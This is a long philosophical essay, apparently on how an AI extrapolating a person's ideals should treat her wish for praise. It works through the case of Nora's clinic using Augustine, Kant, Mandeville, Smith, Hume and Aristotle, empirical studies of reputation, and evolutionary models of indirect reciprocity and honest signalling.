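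Augustine thinks it is far better to resist the desire for praise than to yield to it, and that a person becomes more like God by being purer of it. This ideal is close to the removal view. But the desire tempts even people who are making good progress in virtue, so he asks them at least to love righteousness more than glory, which is close to Smith's ranking. He still does not want people to hide their good deeds. The Gospel of Matthew warns against doing good in order to be seen, but it also tells people to let their good works shine before others. Augustine reconciles the two sayings by holding that people should let their good works be seen in order to lead others to God and to goodness. By analogy, Nora could put up a sign to encourage other donors, but not to draw attention to herself.

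Augustine calls the desire for praise a vice largely for a religious reason, that it competes with the love of God, to whom glory belongs. A reader who does not share that belief can still accept his account of the desire's effects, but those effects are mixed. Augustine thinks people who want power but do not care about esteem are worse, because they do not even fear displeasing those who judge them, and his extreme example is Nero. Whether losing the wish for praise improves a person therefore depends on what else the person wants. An extrapolation that removed the wish but kept greed and the love of power could leave those desires less restrained.

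### The emerald

The Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius wrote in *Meditations* 4.20 that beautiful things are beautiful in themselves and that praise makes them neither better nor worse. An emerald does not deteriorate when nobody praises it. By the same reasoning, Nora's gift was just as generous after the town credited it to the mayor.

To show that Nora lost nothing, the argument needs another premise. Marcus supplies it in *Meditations* 4.8, where he says that what does not make a man worse than he was does not make his life worse or harm him. Being overlooked does not make Nora a worse person, so it does not make her life worse.

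Smith could accept the claim about the emerald, because wanting to deserve praise, whether or not it comes, is possible only if praise does not create the merit. The argument depends on the other premise, and most people would reject what follows from it. Going blind would not make Nora a worse person, but it would surely make her life worse. A strict Stoic denies this, because he holds that virtue is the only real good. The argument gives anyone who disagrees with the Stoics about blindness no reason to agree with them about praise. The comparison also ignores the fact that Nora, unlike an emerald, has wishes, which matters here.

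Marcus gives a different reason in *Meditations* 6.16, where he calls the praise of the many "a clapping of tongues". He says that people who value what others can take from them are bound to become envious, jealous and suspicious. Smith concedes part of this in the last part of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, where he says that a man who wants the approval he merits is exposed to the ignorance and injustice of others, while the happiness of a man who cares only about meriting it is secure. But people run the same kind of risk when they love a friend. The risk gives Nora a reason to want praise less, or to want it mainly from people who judge well. It would justify removing the wish altogether only if what she might gain were not worth the risk.

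### Praise and encouragement, but not esteem

Kant argued in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. A prudent shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as anyone else because honest dealing is good for business does what duty requires, but from another motive. Kant also denies true moral worth to the actions of people who help others simply because they enjoy spreading happiness, though he finds those actions amiable. He puts their motive on the same footing as the inclination to honour, which, when it happens to lead to something useful and right, deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem", the higher regard he reserves for moral worth.

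Kant objects that such motives produce right actions only by luck. He says in the preface that a non-moral motive will now and then lead to lawful actions, but more often to unlawful ones. To show what he values instead, he imagines a philanthropist whose grief has extinguished his sympathy, but who still makes himself help people because it is his duty. Kant says the man's action has genuine moral worth only then.

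If this were a reason to remove the wish for praise from someone's ideal, it would be an equally good reason to remove kindness. Nora would have to lose her pleasure in seeing patients recover as well as in being thanked, and few people would recognise what remained as the person they wish to be. Kant does not ask for this. He holds that people have at least an indirect duty to secure their own happiness, because discontent tempts them to neglect their other duties. Cohen points out in *The Role of Feelings in Kant's Account of Moral Education* that Kant even wanted to preserve the inclinations to be honoured and loved as far as possible, although he generally thought that education should not encourage feelings. In the opening pages of the *Groundwork*, Kant also lists honour with power, wealth and health as things that tend to make people arrogant unless a good will corrects their influence.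 The value of honour then depends on a good will, which is closer to the conditional view than to removal. Kant's theory does imply that Nora earns no moral credit for building a clinic merely to win applause.

### The offspring of flattery and pride

Kant admitted that nobody can be certain of having acted from duty, because even the strictest self-examination may miss a hidden impulse of self-love. A cool observer, he wrote, keeps finding "the dear self" in people's motives. Mandeville had drawn a bolder conclusion seventy years earlier.

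Mandeville's argument starts from pride, which he defined as the tendency to think better of ourselves than an impartial judge would if he knew all our qualities and circumstances (Douglass, *The Dark Side of Recognition*). He thought we look to other people to confirm our opinion of ourselves because we half suspect that it is too high. He later traced pride to "self-liking", an inflated sense of one's own value that needs constant support from other people's approval. He distinguished this from self-love, the instinct to preserve oneself (Liberty Matters, 2020).

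In "An Inquiry into the Origin of Moral Virtue", an essay in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), Mandeville explained how rulers could have used this weakness. They wanted people to give up private pleasures for the public good but could not afford to pay everyone for this, so they used flattery instead. They divided humanity into a base class that follows its appetites and a noble class that masters them, and everyone wanted to belong to the noble class. He concluded that the moral virtues are "the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride".

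Mandeville has to explain why virtuous people seldom seem proud. According to Douglass, he answers that we withhold praise from people whose pride we detect, so proud people must hide it, and a well-bred man is proudest when he hides it well. Mandeville found signs of pride even in people who do good in silence, because their reward is the pleasure of contemplating their own worth. On this account, people who want to deserve praise want the praise of an imagined audience.

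The argument is also a problem for the removal view. Mandeville said that Diogenes the Cynic, the philosopher famous for living in poverty, sacrificed all his other passions to his pride. If so, Nora's wish to be free of vanity might be another form of vanity. Augustine had already noticed that a man who shows contempt for glory cannot prove to suspicious onlookers that he isn't seeking greater glory.

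A modern version comes from the economist Robin Hanson, in blog posts reproduced in the collection *Our Motives*. His 2008 post "Politics isn't about Policy" lists similar slogans, including "Charity isn't about Helping". He means that the purpose people usually give for each activity drives it less than some other function does. High school students, for example, eagerly elect class presidents without much idea of what policies a president could influence. Hanson thinks these elections are really about which social groups will have higher status. He does not argue for the charity slogan in that post, and says he will not support all his claims there.

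In "What Function Music?" (2012), Hanson suggests why people would fail to notice such functions. His *homo hypocritus* likes to think that he believes things only on the evidence, but he also needs to share the beliefs of his associates and leaders, and to let them see that he does. He does this by sharing songs and stories, while consciously denying that they affect his beliefs. If charity works in a similar way, Nora's sincere conviction that she only wants to help is weak evidence that helping is all she wants.

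Hanson claims only that status drives charity more than helping does, so helping may still drive some of it. His claim is also about functions, which can differ from what people want. Hunger functions to keep the body fed, but a person may want a peach for its taste. It is a separate question whether the wish to be good would be discredited if it evolved because it helped people's reputations.

### Smith and Hume in reply

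Smith answers Mandeville in the last part of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* by distinguishing three passions. The first is the love of virtue, which is his name here for the love of praiseworthiness. He ranks the love of true glory, or deserved praise, immediately below it. The third is vanity, a word he uses somewhat more widely here than elsewhere, applying it also to people who want praise for trifles such as dress, or who care more for noisy applause than for the good opinion behind it.

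Vanity, the love of true glory and the love of virtue resemble one another, and Smith thinks Mandeville exploits the resemblance in his argument. The love of true glory shares with vanity the aim of getting esteem, and with the love of virtue the aim of really deserving it. Even a man who wants virtue for its own sake takes pleasure in knowing what others ought to think of him. Smith says Mandeville treats as vanity everything that refers to what other people feel or ought to feel. He calls this the great fallacy of Mandeville's book, which represents a passion as wholly vicious if it is vicious in any degree.

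Smith also describes how the passions differ in practice. A man who wants only the esteem he deserves is easily satisfied and seldom looks for signs of it, while a vain man is never satisfied because he secretly knows he wants more than he deserves. This reply defeats the argument from resemblance, but Mandeville could accept that the three passions differ and still claim that nobody has the love of virtue. That would be a factual claim, but his treatment of silent good deeds makes it hard to test. If both public and secret generosity show pride, no conduct could count against him. His definition of pride also requires people to overrate themselves, so Nora isn't proud in his sense if she wants the town to believe only what is true.

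Smith's friend David Hume, in *Of the Dignity or Meanness of Human Nature*, traced the theory that everyone is selfish to two mistakes. One was to notice that a secret pleasure accompanies every act of virtue or friendship, and infer that people act for the sake of the pleasure. Hume thinks this gets the order backwards, because he enjoys doing good to a friend only as a result of loving the friend. The same answer fits Mandeville's silent benefactor. Nora may enjoy contemplating what she did, but she could hardly enjoy it in that way unless she already cared about having done it.

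Some philosophers also saw that virtuous people care about praise and mistakenly concluded that they want nothing else. Hume replies that vanity mixes with virtue more easily than other passions do. If we find greed or revenge in an apparently good action, we naturally suspect that it was the whole motive. But loving the fame of good actions is so close to loving the actions themselves that a person can hardly love the actions without loving the fame to some degree. The important thing is what someone wants to be famous for. Nero, he says, was as vain about driving a chariot as Trajan was about governing the empire justly. On this account Nero wanted glory for the wrong thing, whereas Augustine held that he despised it.

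Hume concludes that anyone who wants to be famous for good deeds must love virtue. This is too strong, because the mayor who lets the town thank him for Nora's clinic loves the glory of a good deed he did not do. Hume's claim is more plausible for the love of deserved praise, which nobody can satisfy without doing the deed. Even then, Nora might have chosen a clinic over a racecourse only because her neighbours admire clinics. Hume's observation still raises a difficulty for removal. If the love of praise and the love of virtue are as closely mixed in actual people as he says, removing one may weaken the other.

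Suppose Mandeville was nevertheless right about everyone who has lived so far. Kant thought morality could still require what nobody had achieved, and that it would require sincerity in friendship even if no sincere friend had yet existed. Self-ideals are similar. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI discovered that Fred's real motive was hatred, but his hope of becoming someone who hates nobody still counted. If the AI discovered that Nora had built the clinic out of pride, she might still wish to be someone who would have built it without pride.

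### Relying on the wish and granting it

Glaucon's objection still holds despite these replies, since nobody should rely on the wish for praise to keep people honest when they are out of sight. But the object of an unreliable motive can still be worth having. A hospital shouldn't count on a surgeon's desire for her salary to make her careful in operations that nobody reviews, but that doesn't make the salary worthless to her or entitle the hospital to stop paying it.

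An extrapolation could use Nora's wish for praise in two ways. It could let the wish shape the judgment of the improved Nora whom the AI consults. She might then prefer what looks generous to what does the most good, so the removal view has a strong case for keeping the wish out of her judgment. Or it could count praise among the things she would like to have, as when the AI asks her whether to tell the town who paid for the clinic. By then the clinic is open and her reasons for building it can no longer affect the patients, so her unreliable motive gives the AI no reason to refuse her the credit.

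## The case for esteem and recognition as goods in themselves

On the esteem view, being well regarded is a good in itself. This gives an AI a reason to see that Nora gets credit for her clinic, which merely having no reason to refuse her the credit would not. Views of this kind go back at least to Aristotle, though he attached conditions to honour rather than simply calling it good.

### The greatest external good

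In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls honour "surely the greatest of external goods". These are goods outside a person's body and character, such as wealth, power and friends. He argues that the greatest external good must be what we offer to the gods, what people of high position most want, and the prize for the noblest deeds, and that honour is all of these. In Book I he says that people would choose honour even if nothing further came of it, although they also choose it for the sake of happiness.

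Aristotle's argument is better evidence of how highly people rate honour than of why it is good. We may offer the gods honour only because we have nothing else to give them. Aristotle is also inconsistent about whether honour is the greatest external good, since in Book IX he says that friends seem to be. But the esteem view needs only the claim that honour is a good.

Earlier in the work, Aristotle considers whether honour could be the goal of a whole life, and rejects this as too superficial. Honour seems to depend on the people who give it, while the good he is looking for should belong to its possessor and be hard to take away. He adds that people seem to pursue honour to assure themselves that they are good. They want it for their virtue, and from people of practical wisdom who know them. By their own standards, then, virtue must be better than honour.

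The point about dependence shows that honour is a risky good, but so is wealth. The point about assurance is more serious. If honour is only evidence of merit, a person already sure of their merit would have no use for it. But Aristotle's great-souled man in Book IV ("proud" in W. D. Ross's translation) rightly believes that he deserves great things, and he still cares about honour. He takes moderate pleasure in great honours when good people confer them, and despises honour from just anyone or for trivial reasons. He needs no assurance, so honour must be worth something to him apart from being evidence of his merit. Smith reached a similar conclusion about praise from the example of the bribed judges.

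Aristotle also discusses honour on a more ordinary scale. He says people can want it more or less than is right, and can also want it from the right sources and in the right way. We blame the ambitious man for wanting too much honour, and we also blame the unambitious man, who does not want it even for noble deeds. Blaming the unambitious man counts against the removal view, because it treats having no wish for honour at all as a fault. Aristotle admits that ordinary opinion is unsettled on this, since people sometimes praise the unambitious man for his moderation. He had no name for the disposition between the two extremes.

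### How other people enter into self-respect

Aristotle does not explain how the great-souled man comes to know his own worth. The social philosophers Axel Honneth, from Germany, and Charles Taylor, from Canada, both think that nobody can learn their own worth alone.

In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), Honneth built on Hegel and on the social psychologist George Herbert Mead, who held that people become aware of themselves by taking up other people's view of them. Smith had made much the same point by comparing society to a mirror. Honneth distinguished three forms of recognition, each of which makes possible a different attitude toward oneself. Love from parents and friends gives people self-confidence, which is trust in their own needs and feelings. Equal legal rights give them self-respect, the sense of being a responsible person who can make claims on others. Esteem for their abilities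 and contributions gives them self-esteem. Other people can damage each attitude by withholding the recognition that supports it, as a society does when it treats a group's way of life as worthless.

Taylor argued in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people work out who they are in dialogue with others, including those they come to disagree with. If a society keeps showing some of its members a demeaning picture of themselves, they may accept it, and it may hold them back even after the outward obstacles are gone. Taylor therefore called due recognition a vital human need, not merely a courtesy.

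The American political philosopher John Rawls had reached a related conclusion in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He described self-respect as a person's conviction that their plan of life is worth carrying out and their confidence that they can do so. He thought it was perhaps the most important primary good, his term for things that rational people want whatever else they want, because without it nothing may seem worth doing. Rawls believed that people find this conviction hard to keep unless others whom they esteem appreciate what they do. A government cannot hand out self-respect, but it can secure what he called its social bases, including equal basic liberties, through which a society publicly affirms that every citizen has the same standing.

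These arguments show that people need one another's recognition, but people can need something that has no value of its own. Vitamin C, for example, is valuable only because it supports health. If recognition matters only because it produces self-respect, then skilful flattery that produced self-respect would do just as well. Honneth could answer with Hegel's story of a master who forces a slave to acknowledge him. The master gains nothing he can value, because he does not think the slave's judgment counts. On this account, self-respect consists partly in a relationship of mutual respect, which flattery cannot supply.

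This reply makes recognition more than a means, but it applies better to a childhood or a social order than to a single mistake about a clinic. Nora is an adult with a settled view of herself, and she will not lose it just because the town thanked the mayor. If nobody in her life had ever valued anything she did, Honneth's and Rawls's arguments would apply to her much more strongly.

The word "recognition" is also ambiguous between two attitudes. In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall called them recognition respect and appraisal respect. To show someone recognition respect is to take proper account of the fact that they are a person when deciding how to act. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone's character, or of how they conduct themselves in some pursuit. A judge owes a swindler a fair hearing but not admiration. Recognition respect is due to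 everyone equally, while appraisal respect comes in degrees and depends on merit.

The town could give Nora esteem without recognition, or the reverse. It might put up a statue of her and then refuse to let her speak at a public meeting about the clinic's future. Or it might listen to her carefully and conclude that the clinic was a foolish project. Taylor's remarks on demeaned groups, Honneth's on rights and Rawls's on equal citizenship mostly concern recognition. The wish for praise is a wish for esteem, which is a form of appraisal, so only Honneth's remarks on contributions and Rawls's on appreciation support it directly. Everybody's need for recognition doesn't show that Nora's wish for admiration is important.

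### The deceived businessman

If esteem is a good, we still need to say what that good consists in. In *Normative Ethics* (1998), the American moral philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loved him, that his community respected him and that his business was a success. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were pleasant to him so that they could borrow the car, his partner was embezzling from the company, and the community pretended to respect him because he sometimes gave to charity. Was his life as good for him as it would have been if those beliefs had been true?

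A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good for a person and only pain is bad, has to answer that it was, because the two lives contain the same experiences. For the hedonist, the good of esteem is the pleasure of feeling esteemed, and the businessman had that pleasure. The hedonist can still explain why we pity him. Deceptions usually come out and hurt when they do, and as we read we imagine what he would have felt on learning the truth. If this is right, we are pitying him for a pain he never had. Hedonism also implies that an AI concerned only with Nora's good would have no reason to prefer the town's real gratitude to a pretence it could keep up until her death.

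Desire theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The businessman wanted his neighbours to respect him. If someone had offered him the feeling of their respect without the respect itself, he would presumably have refused. He did not get what he wanted, so he was worse off than he believed. But on this theory esteem is good only for people who want it. If Marcus Aurelius had freed himself from the wish for praise, he would have lost nothing when people ignored him. Many desire theorists also count only the desires a person would keep if better informed. They cannot say what Nora's wish for praise is worth until they know whether she would keep it, and extrapolating her wishes requires answering the same question.

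An objective-list theorist holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If being respected is one of these things, the businessman lacked something good for him, and so would Marcus, even if he were indifferent to respect. This is the full esteem view. But not all objective lists include esteem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit offered as possible items moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and the awareness of true beauty. A list like Parfit's could explain much of the businessman's misfortune as a lack of knowledge, since he was wrong about nearly everything that mattered to him. Adding love to the list would explain most of the rest.

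Kagan's case combines several losses, which makes it weak evidence about any one of them. If the man's wife had been faithful, his children had loved him and his business had been sound, and only the neighbours' respect had been a pretence, he would still seem to have missed something, though much less. Part of what bothers us may be that the neighbours made a fool of him. If they instead had no particular opinion of him, and he knew this and didn't mind, it would no longer be obvious that he lacked anything. Kagan's case gives good grounds for thinking that people who want esteem want more than the feeling of it, but much weaker grounds for thinking that esteem is good for people who don't want it.

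Kagan had himself suggested a more cautious way to describe such a man. In *Me and My Life* (1994), he distinguished how well off a person is from how well the person's life goes. Facts that never affect someone's mind or body might make the life worse without making the person worse off. Someone who accepts this could agree that the businessman's life was sad and still agree with the hedonist about how well off he was.

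The neighbours in Kagan's story did not really esteem the businessman. People can also esteem someone sincerely but be wrong about the facts. Nora could therefore believe she is esteemed when she isn't, or be esteemed without deserving it.

| What happens | Nora feels esteemed | The town esteems Nora | The town esteems Nora for what she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora pays, and the town pretends to admire her so that she will keep giving | yes | no | no |
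| The mayor pays, and the town sincerely admires Nora for it | yes | yes | no |
| Nora pays and moves abroad, and never hears that the town admires her | no | yes | yes |

In its simplest form, the esteem view counts the town's esteem as a good for Nora even when the mayor has paid. Smith would say that the town is then applauding another person. A defender of the esteem view could reply that everyone's admirers are mistaken about something, and that if esteem had to be perfectly accurate, nobody would ever have enjoyed any. That is true, but the town's admiration rests entirely on the false belief that Nora paid, and would end if the belief did. If a stranger loved you because he mistook you for his lost brother, his kindness might be pleasant and you might be sorry to lose it, but it would be odd to count his love among the good things in your own life.

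Aristotle would agree, since he says that in truth only the good man deserves honour. The most defensible version of the esteem view is therefore that it is good in itself to be esteemed for what one really is or did. This version agrees with the conditional view about the mayor's clinic, since on both views an AI has no reason to protect thanks that Nora did not earn. The two views still disagree about a case in which Nora has earned the town's admiration but does not care about it, because on the revised esteem view the admiration is still good for her. The revised view also lacks the conditional view's ranking of merit and esteem, so it leaves open whether a great deal of esteem could outweigh a small loss of merit.

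The revised view also implies that Nora gains something if the town admires her without her knowledge after she has moved abroad. Many people will find this hard to believe, but some evidence suggests that a fair number of people care about opinions they will never hear.

### What people give up for a good name

An economist might object that people want a good reputation only for what it brings. Neighbours who admire Nora will invite her to dinner, lend to her, and help her when she is ill. If she wants only those benefits, esteem is like money, and an AI that could secure the benefits directly would have no reason to secure the esteem too. Several researchers have tried to measure how much people want to be well regarded, and their studies differ in how far they can rule out this explanation.

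Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, measured the monetary value people place on public recognition. In their field experiment, members of a YMCA in North Carolina, a community organization that runs gyms, joined a programme to encourage exercise. Some would receive public recognition, meaning that the organizers would tell the other participants by name how often they had attended. Members stated in advance, for each level of attendance they might reach, how much they would pay to receive this recognition or to avoid it. The researchers acted on some of the answers, so members had a reason to be honest. Because each answer applied to a fixed level of attendance, members could not be paying simply for an incentive to exercise more.

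Recognition benefited people who attended often, while those who attended little would pay to avoid it. It also raised attendance by 17 to 23 per cent over a month, according to a 2019 version of the study. Butera and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on charitable behaviour. Recognition led people to do more, but the best performers gained a lot from it and the worst lost a lot. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data from a part of this work in which participants performed a task in a classroom, in a laboratory or online. He reproduced the results and found them robust, apart from two minor problems.

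The payments measure everything that people expect from recognition, including its practical benefits. A gym member might hope that an impressive record would lead to friendships or clients. Participants in the online experiment had less obvious benefits to hope for from one another, so that part of the study answers the objection better. It does not answer it fully, since people who have learned that a good reputation usually brings benefits may still care about it where it brings none. The design also suits the question about Nora because the gym recorded real visits, so members were paying for others to know, or not to know, what they had actually done. That is close to esteem for one's real conduct, and the losses among the lowest performers show that accurate recognition is not good for everyone.

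A price can also be misleading because choosing has emotional effects of its own. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, point out that the usual method of inferring people's welfare from their choices is unreliable when choosing causes guilt, pride or anxiety. Nora might enjoy seeing her name on the clinic and still refuse to pay anything for the plaque, because paying would make her feel vain. The amount she was willing to pay would then be less than the plaque was worth to her.

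Vonasch, Reynolds and colleagues (2018), in *Death Before Dishonor*, asked what people would sacrifice to avoid a bad reputation. They began with the World Values Survey, in which more than 150,000 people rated how important it was to them "to always behave properly; to avoid doing anything people would say is wrong". The average rating on a six-point scale was 4.44, above being very successful (4.02) and being rich (3.14), and just below living in secure surroundings (4.60). But the item mentions behaving properly as well as avoiding criticism, so someone who cared only about deserving praise could also have rated it highly.

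The researchers then gave people hypothetical choices. Seventy per cent of a student sample would rather lose their dominant hand than have a facial swastika tattoo that they could never explain. In an online sample, 40 per cent preferred a year in jail to staying free but being labelled a criminal for life. In another online sample of about 115 people, 53 per cent chose to die immediately rather than live into their nineties while everyone in their community wrongly believed that they abused children. The researchers note that choosing death could be a reasonable judgment about how miserable such a life would be.

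A further question to the same sample removed the misery. Participants could die immediately and leave fond memories behind, or live into their nineties in high esteem and, after death, be permanently and falsely rumoured to have been child abusers. About 30 per cent still chose to die at once. They could not lose a job or a friend through the disgrace, and they would never feel it, so they appear to have wanted something that neither the economist's objection nor hedonism explains. Vonasch and colleagues suggest that they may have been protecting their families, who would have to live with the rumours. Participants may also have imagined dreading the disgrace for decades, if they assumed that they would remember the choice. The choice was also hypothetical, so the answers may partly show what people think it is honourable to say.

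To observe real sacrifices, the researchers deceived students about how prejudiced they were. In one experiment, Florida State University students took a computer test of implicit racial bias, which reported either a fairly low score or an extremely racist one, regardless of how the student performed. The experimenters said they would email each student's name and score to the whole university unless the student held a hand in a container of live worms for a minute. Thirty per cent of those with the racist score chose the worms, compared with 4 per cent of those with the low score. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the alternative was to keep a hand in near-freezing water until the pain became unbearable. Sixty-three per cent of those with the racist score chose the pain, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

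All the students knew their supposed scores whichever option they took, so the worms and the cold water could protect only what others believed about them, not their self-image. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people care about others' opinions separately from what they believe about themselves. They are weak evidence against the economist's objection, however, because a student whom the whole university regards as racist could lose friends and opportunities. Vonasch and colleagues accept much of that objection. They compare a good reputation to a key that unlocks the benefits of society, and describe protecting it as part of a strategy for meeting every other need. The studies were also about disgrace, since Vonasch told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that they concerned what people would do "to not appear immoral". Smith thought that people feel unjust blame much more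 sharply than they enjoy praise, so these results do not show how much Nora would give up for the town's admiration.

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research on the desire for status. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone because that person seems useful to them. They call a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, it drives many kinds of behaviour, it does not derive from another motive, and people have it regardless of culture, sex, age or personality. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four conditions.

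Much of the review's evidence links status to well-being. In one set of studies, people whose groups respected and admired them more were happier and more satisfied with life, with an average standardized coefficient of 0.45, a fairly strong association for research of this kind. When business students took jobs after graduating, their well-being rose if their new colleagues gave them more status than their classmates had, and fell if their status was lower. In the largest study, of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of other needs did. However, the study measured respect by asking people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something. The first question is closer to Darwall's recognition respect than to admiration, so the broadest evidence in the review may support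 recognition more than esteem.

The studies of well-being also cannot separate being esteemed from feeling esteemed. Kagan's businessman would have scored well on any questionnaire. The business students reported their own status, and in a related experiment, changing only how high in status participants felt was enough to change their reported well-being. A hedonist could therefore accept all of these findings.

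Anderson and colleagues test only one other motive from which the desire for status might derive, the need to belong. Status still predicted well-being after researchers controlled for how accepted people felt, and people sometimes seek status in ways that may make others like them less, such as boasting or refusing to ask for help. This is good evidence that wanting admiration differs from wanting affection. It does not address the economist's objection, because status also brings influence, privileges and better access to scarce resources, as the review notes. In a survey of 1,500 office workers that the review cites, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title, but they might have expected the title to lead to better-paid work later.

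A study that Anderson and colleagues mention only in passing comes closest to answering the objection. Bernardo Huberman and two colleagues found in 2004 that participants in five countries would give up some chance of earning money to win applause, although how much varied by country. Applause at the end of an experiment brings no promotion or money. Participants may have learned to like it only because applause elsewhere tends to come with rewards. Even so, by the time they gave up a chance of money for it, they wanted the applause itself.

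## How reputation could have produced a concern to be good, and whether that origin discredits it

A liking for applause could come from natural selection as well as experience. If people with good reputations left more descendants, those descendants would tend to want good reputations, even when having one brings them nothing. This could explain why Nora wants the town to know about her clinic. It is harder to see how it could explain why she wants to deserve the credit, because a reputation depends on what people believe, which may be false.

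### Darwin on the love of praise

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin gave "the love of praise and the dread of blame" a large part in the moral sense, or conscience. He supposed that early humans first learned to help one another because help usually brought help in return, which he called a low motive. He thought praise and blame were a much more powerful stimulus to virtue, and that people care about them because of sympathy, an instinct acquired, like the other social instincts, through natural selection.

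Darwin also used the love of praise to help explain courage. The men most willing to risk their lives for others would on average die younger and leave fewer children, so selection within a tribe should make them rarer. But a man with no deep instinct for self-sacrifice might still risk his life for glory, and his example would make others want glory too. Darwin thought a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat most of its rivals.

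Darwin traced conscience to the social instincts, of which the wish for other people's good opinion is only one. He argued that these instincts are always present, whereas hunger or the desire for revenge is strong for a while and then fades. Someone who has given in to a passing desire later compares it with the instinct that remains, and feels regret. With reason and habit, Darwin thought, a person can come to regard himself as the supreme judge of his own conduct. But he did not explain why wanting to deserve praise would have helped our ancestors more than wanting to receive it.

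### When a good name repays its cost

The biologist Richard Alexander argued in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987) that human morality rests largely on indirect reciprocity. When I help someone, other people who see or hear about it become more willing to help me, whereas in direct reciprocity the person I helped later helps me. In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1998 mathematical model of this idea, each player has a score that rises when they help and falls when they refuse, and players help those whose scores are high enough.

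Suppose everyone gets one chance to give help and one chance to receive it. Giving help loses a person 2 points, receiving it gains them 10, and people help everyone except those they know to be refusers. A helper ends with 8 points. A refuser loses nothing, but only people who haven't heard about him will help him. If half the population has heard, he can expect 5 points, so he would have done better to help. If only one person in ten has heard, he can expect 9, so he does better by refusing.

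Let *c* be the cost of helping, *b* the benefit of receiving help, and *q* the chance that a potential helper knows the other person's reputation. A helper gets *b* − *c* and a refuser gets (1 − *q*)*b*, so helping leaves a person better off than refusing when *q* > *c*/*b*. If the cost is 2 and the benefit is 10, *q* must be above one in five.

The inequality has no term for motives, and what people really did matters only through its effect on what others believe. A refuser who could persuade everyone that he had helped would end with 10, more than any helper. If persuading them used up less than 2 of that, deception would be his best policy. Indirect reciprocity alone therefore selects for seeming good. In this model, the mayor who lets the town thank him for Nora's clinic does better than Nora.

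Later models tie reputation more closely to merit. In Nowak and Sigmund's simplest version, any refusal to help lowers a player's score, even a refusal to help a notorious cheat. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched a large set of possible rules and found eight that keep cooperation stable. Under all eight, a person in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing their good name. But such rules work badly when observers see different things and disagree about who is in good standing. In a 2024 model, Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues found that observers who judge privately can still reach agreement and keep cooperation going if each combines several observations of a person and tolerates an occasional bad act. Judging by several acts should also make reputations harder to fake, although it would not expose someone who behaves well only when he knows people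 are watching.

Uncertainty about who is watching can improve the behaviour even of someone who wants only to be praised. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) points out that nobody can ever be certain of being unobserved. If a person loses 2 by helping and 50 by being seen to refuse, a one-in-twenty chance of a witness makes refusing the worse choice, since its expected loss is 2.5. Selection might therefore favour people who behave most of the time as though someone were watching, which is one possible explanation of generosity in anonymous experiments. Such people would do good in private, but they would need only a cautious habit of acting as if they might be blamed, not a wish to deserve praise.

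### When being good pays better than seeming good

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that selection could favour sincere motives. Suppose two people could run a profitable restaurant together, but each could cheat the other undetected. Two purely self-interested partners would both cheat, and knowing this, they would never open the restaurant. A person who would feel too guilty to cheat could be a good partner, provided others could recognize her. She would forgo the gains from cheating, but she could enter partnerships that others could not. Frank thought that faces, voices and other signs of emotion reveal people's character often enough for this to work.

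Frank's theory still works if detecting cheats is imperfect or takes effort. Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each, an honest person paired with a cheat earns 0 while the cheat earns 6, and two cheats earn 2 each. An honest person can give up 1 to examine candidates and be sure of finding an honest partner, which leaves her with 3. If she picks a partner at random, she can expect 4 times the share of honest people in the population, so examining candidates is worthwhile only if that share is below three quarters. When the share is higher, honest people stop checking, cheats earn more than they do, and the share falls. When it is lower, honest people check and earn 3, while cheats can pair only with each other and earn 2, so the share rises. The population settles at about three quarters honest, and the theory therefore predicts that people who are good and people who merely seem good will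 continue to coexist.

The argument has a gap, because a sincere feeling may not last. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, mention the criticism that people could evolve to be in love today and still defect tomorrow. Their own model doesn't require people to bind their future selves. They start by observing that a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper impresses us more than one who first asks how many pages it has. Someone who doesn't weigh the effort of helping this time probably won't weigh it when helping takes a lot of effort.

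They call their model the envelope game. Suppose Nora needs a treasurer for the clinic. Each month the treasurer gets an envelope stating how much he could gain by stealing, and he can choose whether to open it before deciding whether to steal. Nora sees whether he opened it and whether he stole, then dismisses him or keeps him on. Let an honest month be worth 1 to the treasurer, and let theft bring him 2 in four months out of five and 12 in the fifth. If Nora keeps him, there is an 80 per cent chance of another month, so a lasting honest relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to him. Nora gains 1 from each honest month and loses 6 from a theft. She would rather have no treasurer than one who steals only when the sum is large, because she would lose 0.4 in an average month with him.

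| What the treasurer does | His expected total if Nora dismisses him for looking or stealing | His expected total if Nora dismisses him only for stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks, never steals | 5 | 5 |
| Looks, never steals | 1 | 5 |
| Looks, and steals only when the sum is large | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Always steals | 4 | 4 |

If Nora punishes only theft, the treasurer does best by looking in the envelope and waiting for a large sum to steal, and she loses by employing him. If she also dismisses him for looking, he does best by staying honest and leaving the envelope shut.

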